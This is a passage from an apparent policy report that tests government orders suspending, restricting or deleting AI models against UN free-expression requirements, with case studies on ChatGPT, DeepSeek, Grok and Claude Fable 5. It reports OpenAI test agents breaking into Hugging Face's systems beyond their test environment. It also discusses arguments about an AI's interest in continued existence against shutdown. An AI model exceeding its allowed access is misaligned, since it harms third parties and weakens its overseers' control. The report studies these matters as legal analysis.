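| Suspend tool use | 20 million | 9,800 | 25,000 | $2,500 |
| Suspend everything | 100 million | 10,000 | 400,000 | $40,000 |

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each success costs the victims $1 million, the average harm is $1,000 per attempt. Removing the capability is easily worthwhile at that level of harm, but suspending tool use is not, because users would lose about $2,500 for each further attempt it stopped. Full suspension also fails the test, by a wide margin.

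Full suspension becomes worthwhile only when the average harm reaches $40,000 per attempt. The average would be that high if one attempt in 25 succeeded and did $1 million of damage. This is easy to check, because at 10,000 attempts a day it would mean 400 successful attacks a day, which the victims would notice. The average would also be that high if one attempt in a million caused a $40 billion disaster, such as a long national power cut. This is much harder to check. Such a disaster would happen about once every 100 days, so a month without one would be very weak evidence against the assumption.

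The widest order therefore depends on the assumption that is hardest to test. A government could justify almost any suspension by imagining a large enough disaster, and a company could defeat almost any suspension by calling the probability negligible. The government bears the burden of proof, so it needs evidence for its estimate. It might show that testers using the model got most of the way into a replica of the grid's control system, and that the engineers who run the grid know of nothing that would have stopped them.

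The government should also consider combining the two smaller orders. If the filter caught nine in ten of the 200 attempts a day that remain once tools are disabled, full suspension would stop only 20 more, and the average harm needed to justify it would rise to $400,000 per attempt. If some attackers would move to another model, that figure would rise further.

No human rights court decides cases with a table like this, and free expression has no market price. The 10-cent figure also doesn't show the few sessions that matter enormously, such as when a paramedic uses the model to interpret for a patient. An official should look for those uses separately and exempt them if possible. The arithmetic is useful mainly because, to do it, the government must say how much extra safety it expects from the wider order, and why.

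### Suspension and deletion

A government may want a model it considers dangerous deleted as well as switched off. Deletion is harder to justify than suspension because a mistake is harder to correct. If new tests show that the model was never dangerous, a suspended model can be switched back on the same day, while a deleted one may take months and a lot of money to train again. Deletion also destroys evidence that investigators may need to find out what went wrong and that a judge may need to decide whether the order was lawful.

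Deleting a model often makes the public no safer than suspending it. A model stored on disconnected, well-guarded drives cannot answer questions or attack hospitals, so suspension is equally effective and less intrusive. The exception is when theft of the model would be catastrophic and the company holding it cannot keep it secure. Even then, the government should first ask whether someone else could store it securely.

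A company can end a suspension with one command, but that may not undo the harm to the model's users, so an official should not assume the suspension is harmless. Yıldırım told the European Court that the block had prevented him from pursuing his doctorate, and restoring his website would not have given him back the years he lost.

Deletion would raise a further problem if an AI system had interests of its own. The Covenant protects human beings, so an official applying Article 19(3) need not weigh such interests. But *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) considers what US law should do if some future systems qualified as persons. It responds to the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the historian Yuval Harari and the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, who fear that giving AI rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system.

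Alexander and Simon assume that an AI person would have a right to continued existence, but they argue that a pause would not infringe it if the system's weights and current state are preserved. The pause would restrict only the system's liberty, and the law already allows governments to restrict human liberty for public safety through quarantine, involuntary commitment and pretrial detention. Each of these requires a fair procedure and must be proportionate. A pause is milder than detention in one respect, because the system does not live through the lost time as a prisoner does. Permanent deletion would end the system's existence, so it would need a much stronger justification.

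The argument is persuasive for short pauses, but it depends on somebody switching the system back on. A system left in storage forever keeps its weights but cannot pursue its aims any more than a deleted one can. Alexander and Simon offer the right to continued existence as a working hypothesis, and they do not think that today's language models qualify as persons. An official does not have to settle these questions to require the company to save a complete copy before switching the system off. Saving a copy costs little and benefits users and investigators whether or not the system has interests.

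### Keeping a suspension temporary

Neither OHCHR nor the Conseil d'État says how long a suspension may last before someone must review it. Alexander and Simon ask for "periodic or continual" safety review but don't specify an interval either.

An order needs an expiry date even if a judge approves it early. National laws give some idea of what time limits are workable. In France, a state of emergency cannot continue beyond 12 days unless parliament passes a law to extend it. Under the Turkish law in Yıldırım's case, a prosecutor who blocked a site urgently had 24 hours to submit the order to a judge, who had another 24 hours to decide. But the law set no time limit on a block once a court had approved it. A court itself ordered the YouTube block, which lasted almost two and a half years.

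Fourteen days, the expiry period in the illustrative statute outlined earlier, is a sensible maximum for suspending a widely used AI system. It is close to the French limit, and it gives a company time to install a filter and testers time to try to defeat it. If the decisive test takes three days, the order should last about four. If hospitals have lost a tool they rely on, the regulator should review that part of the order every day. Every order should lapse unless the government renews it.

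Fortnightly renewals could still add up to a permanent ban, so each renewal should depend on fresh evidence. Suppose that, in the invented example, the government had good reason to suspend everything on the first day. Two weeks later, the model is as dangerous as before, but engineers have improved the filter so that it stops 9,990 of the 10,000 daily attempts. Keeping the whole model offline would now stop only ten more attempts a day than the filter, while depriving users of almost 100 million sessions a day. To justify that, the average harm per attempt would have to be about $1 million, 25 times the original threshold.

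If the filter has not improved, the government may have grounds to extend the suspension for a second or third fortnight. But once nobody can name a further test or repair that might bring the system back, the suspension is permanent in practice. The government should then either lift it or openly seek a permanent withdrawal and show that a ban with no end is proportionate.

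## Step five: authorisation, notice and remedies

OHCHR's last three requirements are procedural: prior authorisation, advance notice and redress. In the earlier steps, the official has been judging the government's own case, and a regulator that has warned about a chatbot for six months will find it easy to conclude that suspending it is necessary.

### Who should approve the order?

OHCHR asks for prior authorisation by "a court or another independent adjudicatory body", to keep political, commercial and other improper influence out of the decision. Commercial influence is a concern with AI because a developer could gain millions of users if a regulator took its main rival offline, and that same developer may have supplied the test results that prompted the order.

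Getting a court order can take too long. If AI agents are disabling another hospital's computers every 20 minutes, they will reach 144 hospitals in the two days a court might take to decide. The government can ask the company to stop the agents before it has an order, but it needs one if the company refuses or doesn't answer.

One solution is a duty judge, on call day and night, as some countries already have for urgent warrants. The regulator sends the evidence, explains it by phone and gets an answer within an hour. This arrangement fits OHCHR's wording exactly, though in the hospital example three hospitals would be harmed during the delay. A judge woken at 3 a.m. may also not understand the evidence and may hear only the regulator's side. Courts can reduce this problem by putting a technical adviser on the same rota and letting the company join the call.

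A second design lets an official act first, but the order lapses unless someone confirms it within a fixed time. India's 2017 rules on suspending telecommunications worked this way. Normally only the top civil servant in the national or a state home department could order a suspension. In "unavoidable" circumstances a senior officer could order one instead, but the order lapsed if the top civil servant did not confirm it within 24 hours. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, a case about the shutdown in Kashmir, the Supreme Court of India (2020) held that the confirmation must not be a formality and that the officer must explain why the circumstances were unavoidable.

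The automatic lapse is a good idea because the order ends if the government does nothing. But the person who confirms the order belongs to the same government. If a judge confirmed it instead, the design would serve OHCHR's purpose but still wouldn't fit its wording, because nobody independent would have approved the first 24 hours. That is long enough to keep a chatbot offline on election day. The law should therefore allow provisional orders only when waiting an hour for a judge would cause serious harm, and it should forbid a second provisional order on the same facts.

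The third design gives the decision to an independent technical regulator, whose staff can read test results better than most judges. But OHCHR's wording includes the word "adjudicatory", and a regulator that investigates a company, tests its model and then signs the order is not adjudicating, even if ministers cannot dismiss its staff. It serves only part of the purpose, because it is free of political pressure but still judges its own case. A separate panel that hears both the investigators and the company, and can refuse the order, would fit the wording. The European Commission's power to require the withdrawal of a model lacks this separation.

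A recent Kenyan judgment shows the legal risk of leaving the decision to administrators. A 2025 law let a national cybercrime committee disable access to websites and apps it suspected of hosting unlawful content. On 2 July 2026 the High Court struck down this power because the committee could act without judicial oversight, according to ARTICLE 19's *Court strikes down unconstitutional provisions of Kenya’s Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026). ARTICLE 19's East African office was one of the petitioners, so this account comes from the winning side. The case also concerned judgments about content, and a court might be more willing to let specialists judge whether a model can hack into a power station. Even so, a government that relies on a regulator alone should expect the same challenge.

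These designs work best together. The regulator would gather the evidence, a duty judge would normally decide, and a provisional order would cover the rare case that cannot wait an hour.

### Advance notice

Under OHCHR's fifth requirement, the public and service providers must hear about a shutdown before it begins. Maheshwari and Daka (2024) argue in *Curtains over Connectivity* that shutdown orders should be published so that people can make other arrangements and go to court. In March 2026 the authorities in Jammu and Kashmir suspended text messages and prepaid mobile data. According to SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, students applying to sit a national entrance exam then had great difficulty getting the one-time passwords they needed. With a few days' warning, many could have applied early.

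A notice about an AI system should name the version or function that the government is suspending, the legal power it is using and the judge who approved the order. It should also give the reasons, the end date, the conditions for restoring the system sooner and the court that will hear a challenge. If a notice said only that "the regulator has suspended certain AI services for safety reasons", a hospital would not know whether its own software would work the next day.

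Some details would be dangerous to publish, such as the exact question that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent. The Indian judgment handles this sensibly by requiring a government that wants to withhold part of an order to make a specific claim on affidavit. The court then decides whether the government's reason outweighs the challengers' interest in seeing that part. Under this rule, the regulator could black out the question but not the fact that the case concerns nerve agents.

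OHCHR's wording makes no exception for cases in which notice would defeat the order. Suppose police learn that criminals plan to use an AI model to attack a port's computers on Friday. If the regulator announces on Wednesday that it will suspend the model on Thursday evening, the criminals will attack on Thursday morning. A company that is hiding a dangerous model could also copy it to a server abroad within hours of a warning. In that case the government can serve the order on the data centre that houses the machines and tell the company once they are off.

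An order that the public hears about only afterwards does not meet the notice requirement as OHCHR wrote it, but it can still be lawful because Article 19(3) does not itself require advance notice. The government should have to persuade the judge that advance notice would tip someone off. The delay in telling the public should normally end when the system goes offline, since users will notice then anyway. Hospitals that depend on the model could get a confidential warning an hour earlier, so that staff can start sorting brain scans by hand. Most orders, such as one against a chatbot that gives bad advice about medicines, will not need secrecy.

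### How far India has obeyed its own court

India is the best test of whether duties to publish and review shutdown orders work in practice, because it shuts down the internet often and has had both duties since the Supreme Court decided *Anuradha Bhasin* in January 2020. During the case, the government showed the judges only sample orders, saying it would be difficult to produce them all because officials were changing them daily. The judges rejected this excuse and held that the authorities must publish every suspension order so that people could challenge it, although the 2017 rules did not mention publication. They also required a committee to review each suspension at least every seven working days. The committee consists of three senior officials, so it lacks the independence OHCHR asks for.

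Compliance has been poor. Maheshwari and Daka cite a report by two rights groups, which found that 18 of India's 28 states shut down the internet at least once between January 2020 and December 2022, and that 11 of them did not publish their orders. Verfassungsblog's *Why don't they just stop stopping the internet?* recounts that when campaigners filed information requests, Meghalaya's government admitted it didn't know about the judgment. Such requests are a poor substitute for publication, because officials can take 30 days to answer and most shutdowns are over by then.

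New national rules in November 2024 codified the duty to publish shutdown orders and limited each suspension to 15 days. SFLC.in's *Assessing legality of internet shutdown orders in India under the Telecom Act* reviews orders from 2025 and 2026 and finds that authorities still did not proactively publish most of them. Officials in several states cited the repealed 2017 rules, and a police superintendent in Bihar cited no law at all. Orders in Assam ran "until further orders", which both the judgment and the new rules forbid. SFLC.in discusses selected orders and doesn't calculate a compliance rate, so its review cannot show whether compliance has improved since 2022. Jammu and Kashmir has made some progress, with orders from early 2025 specifying the rule, the cell towers and the period, though the public rarely saw them in advance.

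A week-long shutdown in the Malkangiri district of Odisha shows how officials can make review useless without openly defying it. In December 2025 the state government issued seven orders in a row, each lasting between 12 and 36 hours. SFLC.in could not find any of them on the state's official website, although newspapers printed the text of some. The 2017 rules gave the review committee five working days to meet, so each order would have expired before the committee had to look at it.

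The Supreme Court has criticised the government but has done little to enforce its judgment. In January 2024 one of its judges told the government that review orders "are not meant to be put in the cupboard", as Newslaundry's *SC tells govt to publish review panels orders on JK internet curbs* (2024) reports. But the court dismissed a separate application to enforce the guidelines, saying the case was already closed, according to Scroll.in's *Supreme Court dismisses plea seeking enforcement of guidelines on internet shutdowns*.

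Publishing a shutdown order can help courts stop an unlawful one. In 2022 West Bengal's government cut the internet to stop cheating in exams and published its order only after someone sued. Once the High Court could read the order, it suspended the shutdown as disproportionate.

A law on AI suspension orders should therefore set a consequence for keeping an order secret. India's 2017 rules made an unconfirmed order lapse after 24 hours, and an AI law could do the same to an order that the regulator has not published. The law should also count successive orders against the same system as one, so that a government cannot avoid review by issuing a new order every day.

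### Why court challenges fail

OHCHR names four common obstacles for people who challenge a shutdown. Courts are slow, some judges dismiss cases as moot once service returns, others know little about the technology, and many legal systems give governments wide discretion on national security.

The Kashmir case shows both delay and deference. The judgment came five months into the shutdown. The Leaflet, an Indian legal news site, reported that day that the judges "stopped short of calling the shutdown" illegal. They told the government to review its own orders. Four months later, campaigners told the Supreme Court of India that the government had not set up a review committee. Kashmir did not get 4G mobile internet back until February 2021, after 550 days, according to Human Rights Watch's *India*.

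Courts can be much faster. On election day in August 2021, Zambia's communications regulator blocked WhatsApp, Facebook and other platforms. Chapter One Foundation, a Zambian rights organisation, sued the next day, and the High Court suspended the block. The platforms were back after 48 hours, according to Freedom House, a US organisation that monitors political freedom. In Kenya, seven organisations, including the bloggers' association BAKE, sued over past and possible future shutdowns on 14 May 2025. BAKE says a judge barred everyone being sued from interfering with internet access until the court had heard the case. The order protected users immediately, but the case was still pending when Access Now published its figures for 2025.

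Zambia's case ended in March 2022 with a settlement that the court adopted as a judgment. OHCHR overstates the result when it cites the case as one in which a court barred an authority from imposing future shutdowns. In *Chapter One Foundation Limited v Zambia Information and Communications Technology Authority* (High Court for Zambia, 2022), the regulator promises only not to interrupt access "outside of their legal regulatory powers", which it was already bound not to do. It also makes a more useful promise to tell the public the cause of any disruption within 36 hours, but a two-day block could be three-quarters over before the public learned the cause. Each side paid its own costs, and nobody received compensation.

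An AI suspension order that lasts 14 days will usually end before a court can give a full judgment. The law should therefore guarantee a quick first hearing, within perhaps three days, at which the judge can change part of the order without deciding the whole case, for example by restoring hospitals' accounts while keeping the public chatbot offline. Courts must also be willing to rule after the system is back, which OHCHR expressly requires. The Conseil d'État, for example, annulled the TikTok block in New Caledonia ten months after it ended. Such a ruling comes too late for the users who lost access, but the government has to take it into account before it issues another order.

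Judicial deference may be a bigger problem with AI than with riots, because a judge can form some view of whether a town is peaceful but not of whether a model could design a virus. A court-appointed expert could examine the regulator's tests and explain them to the judge.

Compensation should depend on what the government knew at the time. Suppose early tests suggest that a model can break into water systems, but better tests nine days later show that it can't. The order was a mistake, but if the evidence justified it on the first day, it did not violate the Covenant, so the Covenant doesn't require the state to pay compensation. If the regulator never ran any tests, users and businesses should receive compensation that reflects their losses. Awards as small as those against Togo and Senegal would do little for a firm that went bankrupt during the suspension.

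### Who could challenge an AI suspension order?

The developer is the obvious party to challenge the order, because it receives the order, holds the technical evidence and can afford lawyers. But its interests differ from those of its users. A developer that needs the same regulator's approval for its next model may quietly accept an unlawful order, or settle by removing answers the government dislikes.

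Business customers suffer a clear financial loss but often have no influence over the regulator. A firm that sells a translation tool built on the model can show how many customers left each day, but may not know why the regulator considered the model dangerous. It can argue effectively only if the government publishes its reasons.

Users have the strongest claim under Article 19 because they lose the information, but they are the least likely to sue because each usually loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Some courts will also want proof that the loss matters to the particular user. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a complaint from law academics who depended on YouTube but rejected one from a man who could find his music elsewhere. A deaf student who relies on a model for captions would probably meet that standard, while someone who uses it to plan holidays might not.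 Organisations brought the Zambian case and the Kenyan case of 2025, and a law on AI orders should let them sue on users' behalf.

Users abroad may have no remedy. Article 2(1) of the Covenant obliges a state to secure the rights of people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. If a government orders a model withdrawn worldwide, a teacher in another country may lose access without being able to challenge the order in either country's courts. The developer is then the only party likely to represent her interests, which is a reason to let it raise its users' rights as well as its own.

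### Should a developer resist a safety order?

OHCHR asks telecommunications companies to use every lawful means to stop a shutdown order from taking effect, including all the remedies national courts offer, and to disclose as much as the law allows. If they have to comply, it asks them to carry out the order narrowly and keep communication as open as possible.

A few companies have done some of this. CM Pak, a mobile operator, challenged Pakistan's practice of suspending networks and won in the Islamabad High Court in 2018, but the Supreme Court overturned the ruling two years later. Most companies are less active. OHCHR reports that only two of 15 companies operating in Africa answered a survey about how they handle shutdowns. Some governments threaten companies' staff and equipment, so a company that stays silent is not always indifferent. A court order can help a company that wants to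 refuse. According to TechCabal's *Kenya bars Safaricom, Airtel, regulator from future internet shutdowns* (2025), the Kenyan order of May 2025 binds the operators Safaricom and Airtel as well as the state, so an official who demands a shutdown is asking them to disobey a judge. SFLC.in's *Statement on Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) goes further than OHCHR and calls on internet providers to stop enforcing shutdown orders.

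There is a good case for asking AI developers to resist too. A developer knows better than anyone whether a smaller measure would work, and it may be the first to see that officials care more about answers criticising the president than about the danger they cite. If developers always gave in, a government could take a popular chatbot offline just by sending a letter.

But a telecoms company carries other people's messages and did not cause the riot the government fears, whereas an AI developer built the system said to be dangerous and earns money while it runs. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, on which OHCHR relies, also call for companies to prevent and address the harm they cause themselves. If a developer's agents are attacking hospitals, those principles require it to stop them, with or without an order. If it spent a week in court first, it would protect its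 users' access but endanger patients' lives.

Carrying out an order narrowly is also riskier when a developer does it than when a phone company does. A phone company spares people who have done nothing wrong if it reads an order to cut "the city centre" as covering six streets rather than ten. But a developer may leave the danger in place if it decides for itself that an order against "autonomous use" allows agents to run for up to an hour. The developer should propose the narrower reading to the judge and follow the wider one until the judge answers.

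The developer's duty should therefore depend on what the order is for. If a judge has approved the order, or officials have given specific evidence of an urgent danger, the developer should switch the system off before challenging anything in the order that goes too far. It should also preserve a copy of the system and its logs, and tell users what has happened. If the order identifies no danger, or demands changes to the chatbot's answers about politicians, the developer should contest it before complying, as OHCHR asks phone companies to do. If the case is unclear, it can comply for a day or two while it seeks an urgent hearing. A short loss of access usually does less damage than a mistake about a dangerous system, provided the hearing takes place.

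## Five orders tested against the six requirements

Governments have already ordered AI systems offline, or given orders with much the same effect. Three of the five cases below concern real orders, and two are hypothetical. OHCHR wrote its six requirements for internet shutdowns. Most of these orders are not internet shutdowns, but the requirements still work as a checklist. No court or UN body is known to have applied them to any of these orders, so the verdicts below are this report's own. The second requirement covers whether an order has a permitted aim and can achieve it, and the third covers whether milder measures are available and how much harm the order does.

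### Halting a developer's agents after a break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for people to download. According to OpenAI, the attack was over before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then contained the agents itself, and its later pauses in training were also voluntary. Suppose a regulator had instead ordered OpenAI to stop the agents and keep them off until inspectors had checked the test environment.

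Hardly anyone outside the company would lose anything, so this order would not be a shutdown and would barely affect freedom of expression. Its aim is easy to establish, because Hugging Face and its customers have a right not to have their systems broken into. The regulator could also cite an actual break-in, whereas most safety orders rely on a prediction. The order would work as long as the agents ran only on machines that OpenAI controlled.

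A milder measure would leave the agents running but disconnect their machines from the internet. The developer could then continue the test and learn what its agents can do. But these agents had already reached systems outside the test, so the regulator could reasonably want a full stop while engineers found out how they did it. An order to halt all of OpenAI's training, or to take ChatGPT offline, would need evidence that the same fault existed there.

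A legal basis is the hardest requirement to meet. Hacking is a crime almost everywhere, but a law that punishes hackers does not necessarily let an official stop a company's experiment. The EU's power over AI models probably does not cover one that a company uses only for internal tests. Export controls, which the US government had used against another developer a month earlier, are a poor fit for agents that nobody abroad is using. A regulator without a specific statute would probably have to ask a court for an injunction.

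That would at least meet the requirement of independent approval. The attack had ended before anyone knew who should receive the order, so the regulator had time to find a judge. If the agents had still been breaking into other companies, it would have needed a duty judge or a provisional order.

Advance notice to the public would serve little purpose, since nobody outside OpenAI would need to prepare for the loss. The regulator should still publish the order the same day, so people can see what it did and why. OpenAI could challenge the order in court and ask for compensation if the regulator had blamed the wrong agents.

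### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted against two chatbots under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Article 58 lets such an authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing" personal data. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so a ban on processing Italians' data is in practice a ban on serving them.

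The Garante issued its order against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. It also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. The order took effect immediately, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. On 11 April the Garante listed the changes it wanted and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to make most of them. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after the block began.

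The DeepSeek order came even faster. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they stored it, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. The order had no end date, and it did not lead to a quick settlement like the one that brought ChatGPT back.

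Both orders had a good legal basis. The regulation is public and names the authority and the measure. It gives little guidance on how long a limitation may last, but it confines the power to personal data, so the Garante could not have used it to restrict a chatbot for helping people make poison.

Protecting privacy is a permitted aim because privacy is a right of others. The ChatGPT order served that aim only partly. It stopped OpenAI from collecting new conversations from Italians, but it did nothing about the Italian data the model had already learned from, and OpenAI had fixed the bug before the order. The DeepSeek order served its aim better, because the concern was what happened to people's data on the companies' servers, and stopping users from sending data would keep it off those servers.

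The best evidence that the ChatGPT order was disproportionate is that on 11 April the Garante gave OpenAI a list of changes and a deadline. It could have done that on 30 March and left the chatbot running, with a ban to follow if OpenAI missed the deadline. The Garante's defenders can reply that OpenAI moved quickly only because it had lost a national market. That may be true, but the threat of a ban would have put OpenAI under much the same pressure, and Italians would have kept their access.

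A deadline would have achieved much less with DeepSeek, which denied that it had to obey. DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so Italians could use the same model through another company or on their own computers without sending anything to DeepSeek. The availability of copies usually weakens the case for an order, but here it made the order less harmful, because the danger came from where the data went rather than from what the model could do. The order was probably proportionate at first, but an open-ended order needs regular review to remain proportionate.

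The Garante is legally independent of the government, but it both investigated these companies and decided against them, so it only partly meets the requirement of independent approval. Its president signed the ChatGPT order alone under an urgency rule, subject to confirmation by the full board. Users had no advance notice of either order. The companies could challenge the orders in court, though OpenAI chose to negotiate. It is less clear that an ordinary user could have sued, because each order was addressed to a company.

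### The national blocks on Grok

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and is also available on his social network X. In early 2026 it caused an outcry because people were using it to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute.

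The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) sent X and xAI two formal notices before it restricted Grok. According to TechNode Global (2026), the notices demanded technical safeguards against unlawful images, but the companies' replies relied mainly on users to report such images afterwards. Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026) reports that MCMC then told internet providers to restrict Grok on websites and mobile platforms. X itself stayed available. MCMC lifted the restriction after 12 days, when X confirmed that it had put the required measures in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026).

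Indonesia's block was less precise. According to the Indonesian newspaper Kompas (2026), the communications minister did not say which Grok services the block covered or how long it would last. Grok still answered questions on its own site and on X when Kompas tried it on the morning of 12 January, although only paying subscribers could freely create and edit images. Many X users had meanwhile complained that their direct messages were failing, but Kompas does not establish why. If the block was the cause, Indonesia had interfered with private communication to stop an image tool.

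The ministry restored access about three weeks after the order. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying it did so on "a conditional basis and under strict supervision". Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reports that X had first sent a written statement of how it planned to prevent misuse.

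No major rights group seems to have objected publicly to either block, though a local objection could easily have gone unnoticed abroad. Groups that campaign against shutdowns may have sympathised with the women in the pictures, or may not have seen an AI image tool as a means of communication. *Grok and the limits of national law in a borderless digital world* (2026), an opinion article in The Jakarta Post, argued against seeing the restrictions merely as censorship.

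Indonesia is a party to the ICCPR, but Malaysia is not, so the requirements are only a benchmark for Malaysia's order. Both governments had a strong aim, because a sexualised image made without a person's consent violates that person's privacy. The case is even stronger when the person is a child.

Indonesia's and Malaysia's laws were weaker and meet the first requirement only in part. Indonesia relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026) identifies Article 9, which requires providers to keep prohibited information off their systems. The article also prohibits content that causes public unrest, so the next minister could use it against a chatbot that criticises the government. Malaysia cited section 233 of its communications act, which makes obscene and grossly offensive content an offence.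 That section explains what was wrong with the images, but it does not in itself authorise blocking a service.

Malaysia's order to block Grok was probably proportionate. The danger came from Grok's editing of photographs of real people, so the obvious milder measure was to switch off that function alone. Internet providers cannot easily do that, because they see only encrypted traffic to the service. xAI could do it, and Malaysia asked for safeguards twice before it blocked Grok. Users lost one of several chatbots for 12 days, and the regulator ended the restriction once the company had acted.

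Indonesia's order is harder to defend. The ministry announced an investigation on 7 January and ordered the block three days later, without specifying its scope. It had good reason to act quickly because new images kept appearing. But it kept the whole chatbot suspended longer than Malaysia did over the same fault, and it would have to explain why.

Neither government had independent approval. Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, told reporters that he had "instructed" the restriction after reading the regulator's report, according to Bernama (2026). In Indonesia the ministry gave the order. Malaysia had at least warned the companies, but in both countries the public learned of the block as it began. Users could in principle have gone to court. Indonesian journalists challenged internet shutdowns in Papua and won in a Jakarta administrative court in 2020, but nobody is known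 to have challenged the Grok block in court.

An earlier Turkish order against Grok did better on procedure. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked some of the chatbot's posts for insulting the president, the founder of the republic and religious values. The order left the rest of Grok available. But even with a judge's approval, protecting a president from insults is a much weaker reason for restricting expression than protecting children from sexual images.

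### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and both were offline three days later. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

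The US government ordered this in slightly different terms. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a Commerce Department letter to Anthropic, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, Americans included. The government let approved US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

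Anthropic and the administration disagree about why the order was issued. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government had learned of it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only as a last resort after Anthropic refused. He says the flaw made a "cyber weapon" operable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports this account alongside Anthropic's view that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor weaknesses. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

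#### Was there a clear law?

The letter used an established power under US export rules. The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, and has often done so for advanced chips bound for China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

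Lawyers dispute whether the export rules cover a chatbot. When a person in France types a question to Fable, the model stays on a server and the user receives only an answer, not the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules restrict the "release" of technology, and that the department has in the past treated cloud computing as a service outside them. The essay also notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from every country.

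The government could answer that access can be equivalent to a release, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. According to the essay, however, the rules do not treat ordinary compiled software as released to a foreign national in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and finds the legal framework at least plausible. He argues that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain the information needed to build a cyber weapon. But he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not go that far. He wrote before the letter became public, and the letter weakens his argument because it is directed at the models rather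 than at particular answers.

A US court could still side with the government, but OHCHR's requirement of a clear law is stricter. The order probably fails it, because nobody reading the export rules on 11 June could have foreseen that they allowed the government to withdraw a chatbot worldwide.

#### Was it necessary and proportionate?

Preventing cyberattacks is a permitted aim, but some signs suggest another motive. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was already in a legal fight with Anthropic and publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

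Other facts suggest that the concern about security was genuine. The government's dealings with Anthropic centred on the safeguards, and it lifted the controls when the company had improved those safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. That request came after the Fable order, so it is only modest evidence of what officials wanted on 12 June. On balance, the security aim was probably genuine.

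The public evidence does not show that the order could achieve its aim. Anthropic reports that several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable in its tests. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. If that is right, an attacker who lost Fable could have switched to another model the same evening. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government may have had classified evidence of something worse. But the burden of proof is on the government, and it published no reply.

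A milder measure also existed, at least by the end. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter wrongly blocks some ordinary programming requests but leaves the rest of the model available. Such a filter takes time to build, so a short suspension could have been proportionate if the flaw was as serious as Sacks says and Anthropic had refused to act.

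Nationality was a poor criterion for deciding who could use Fable. The order barred a Brazilian engineer in Texas who was using it to repair hospital software, but left an American criminal free to use it. Both then lost access, because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. The Covenant obliges the United States to protect the expression of everyone in its territory, whatever their nationality, so the government would need a reason to think that foreign users as a group were dangerous.

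The order covered only two models, which counts in the government's favour. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online, so most users had a reasonable substitute. This reduced the harm, but the order was probably still disproportionate, because even a small harm needs some benefit to justify it and the published evidence shows very little benefit. If there were proof that Fable gave attackers something they couldn't get from any other public model, that would change the verdict for the first days, but not for the use of nationality.

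#### Approval, notice and redress

No judge or independent body is known to have approved the letter before Lutnick sent it. It reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. Users learned of it from Anthropic, and the text became public only when Bloomberg published it four days later. The order fails both requirements.

Redress was available but slow. Anthropic complied, criticised the order in public and negotiated. In the settlement it promised the government early access to future models and more help with testing. A customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Fable was back eight days later. The United States has joined the ICCPR but does not let people enforce it directly in its courts, so Legion had to rely on American law. According to the Harvard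 Law Review essay, Legion argued, among other things, that Fable's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

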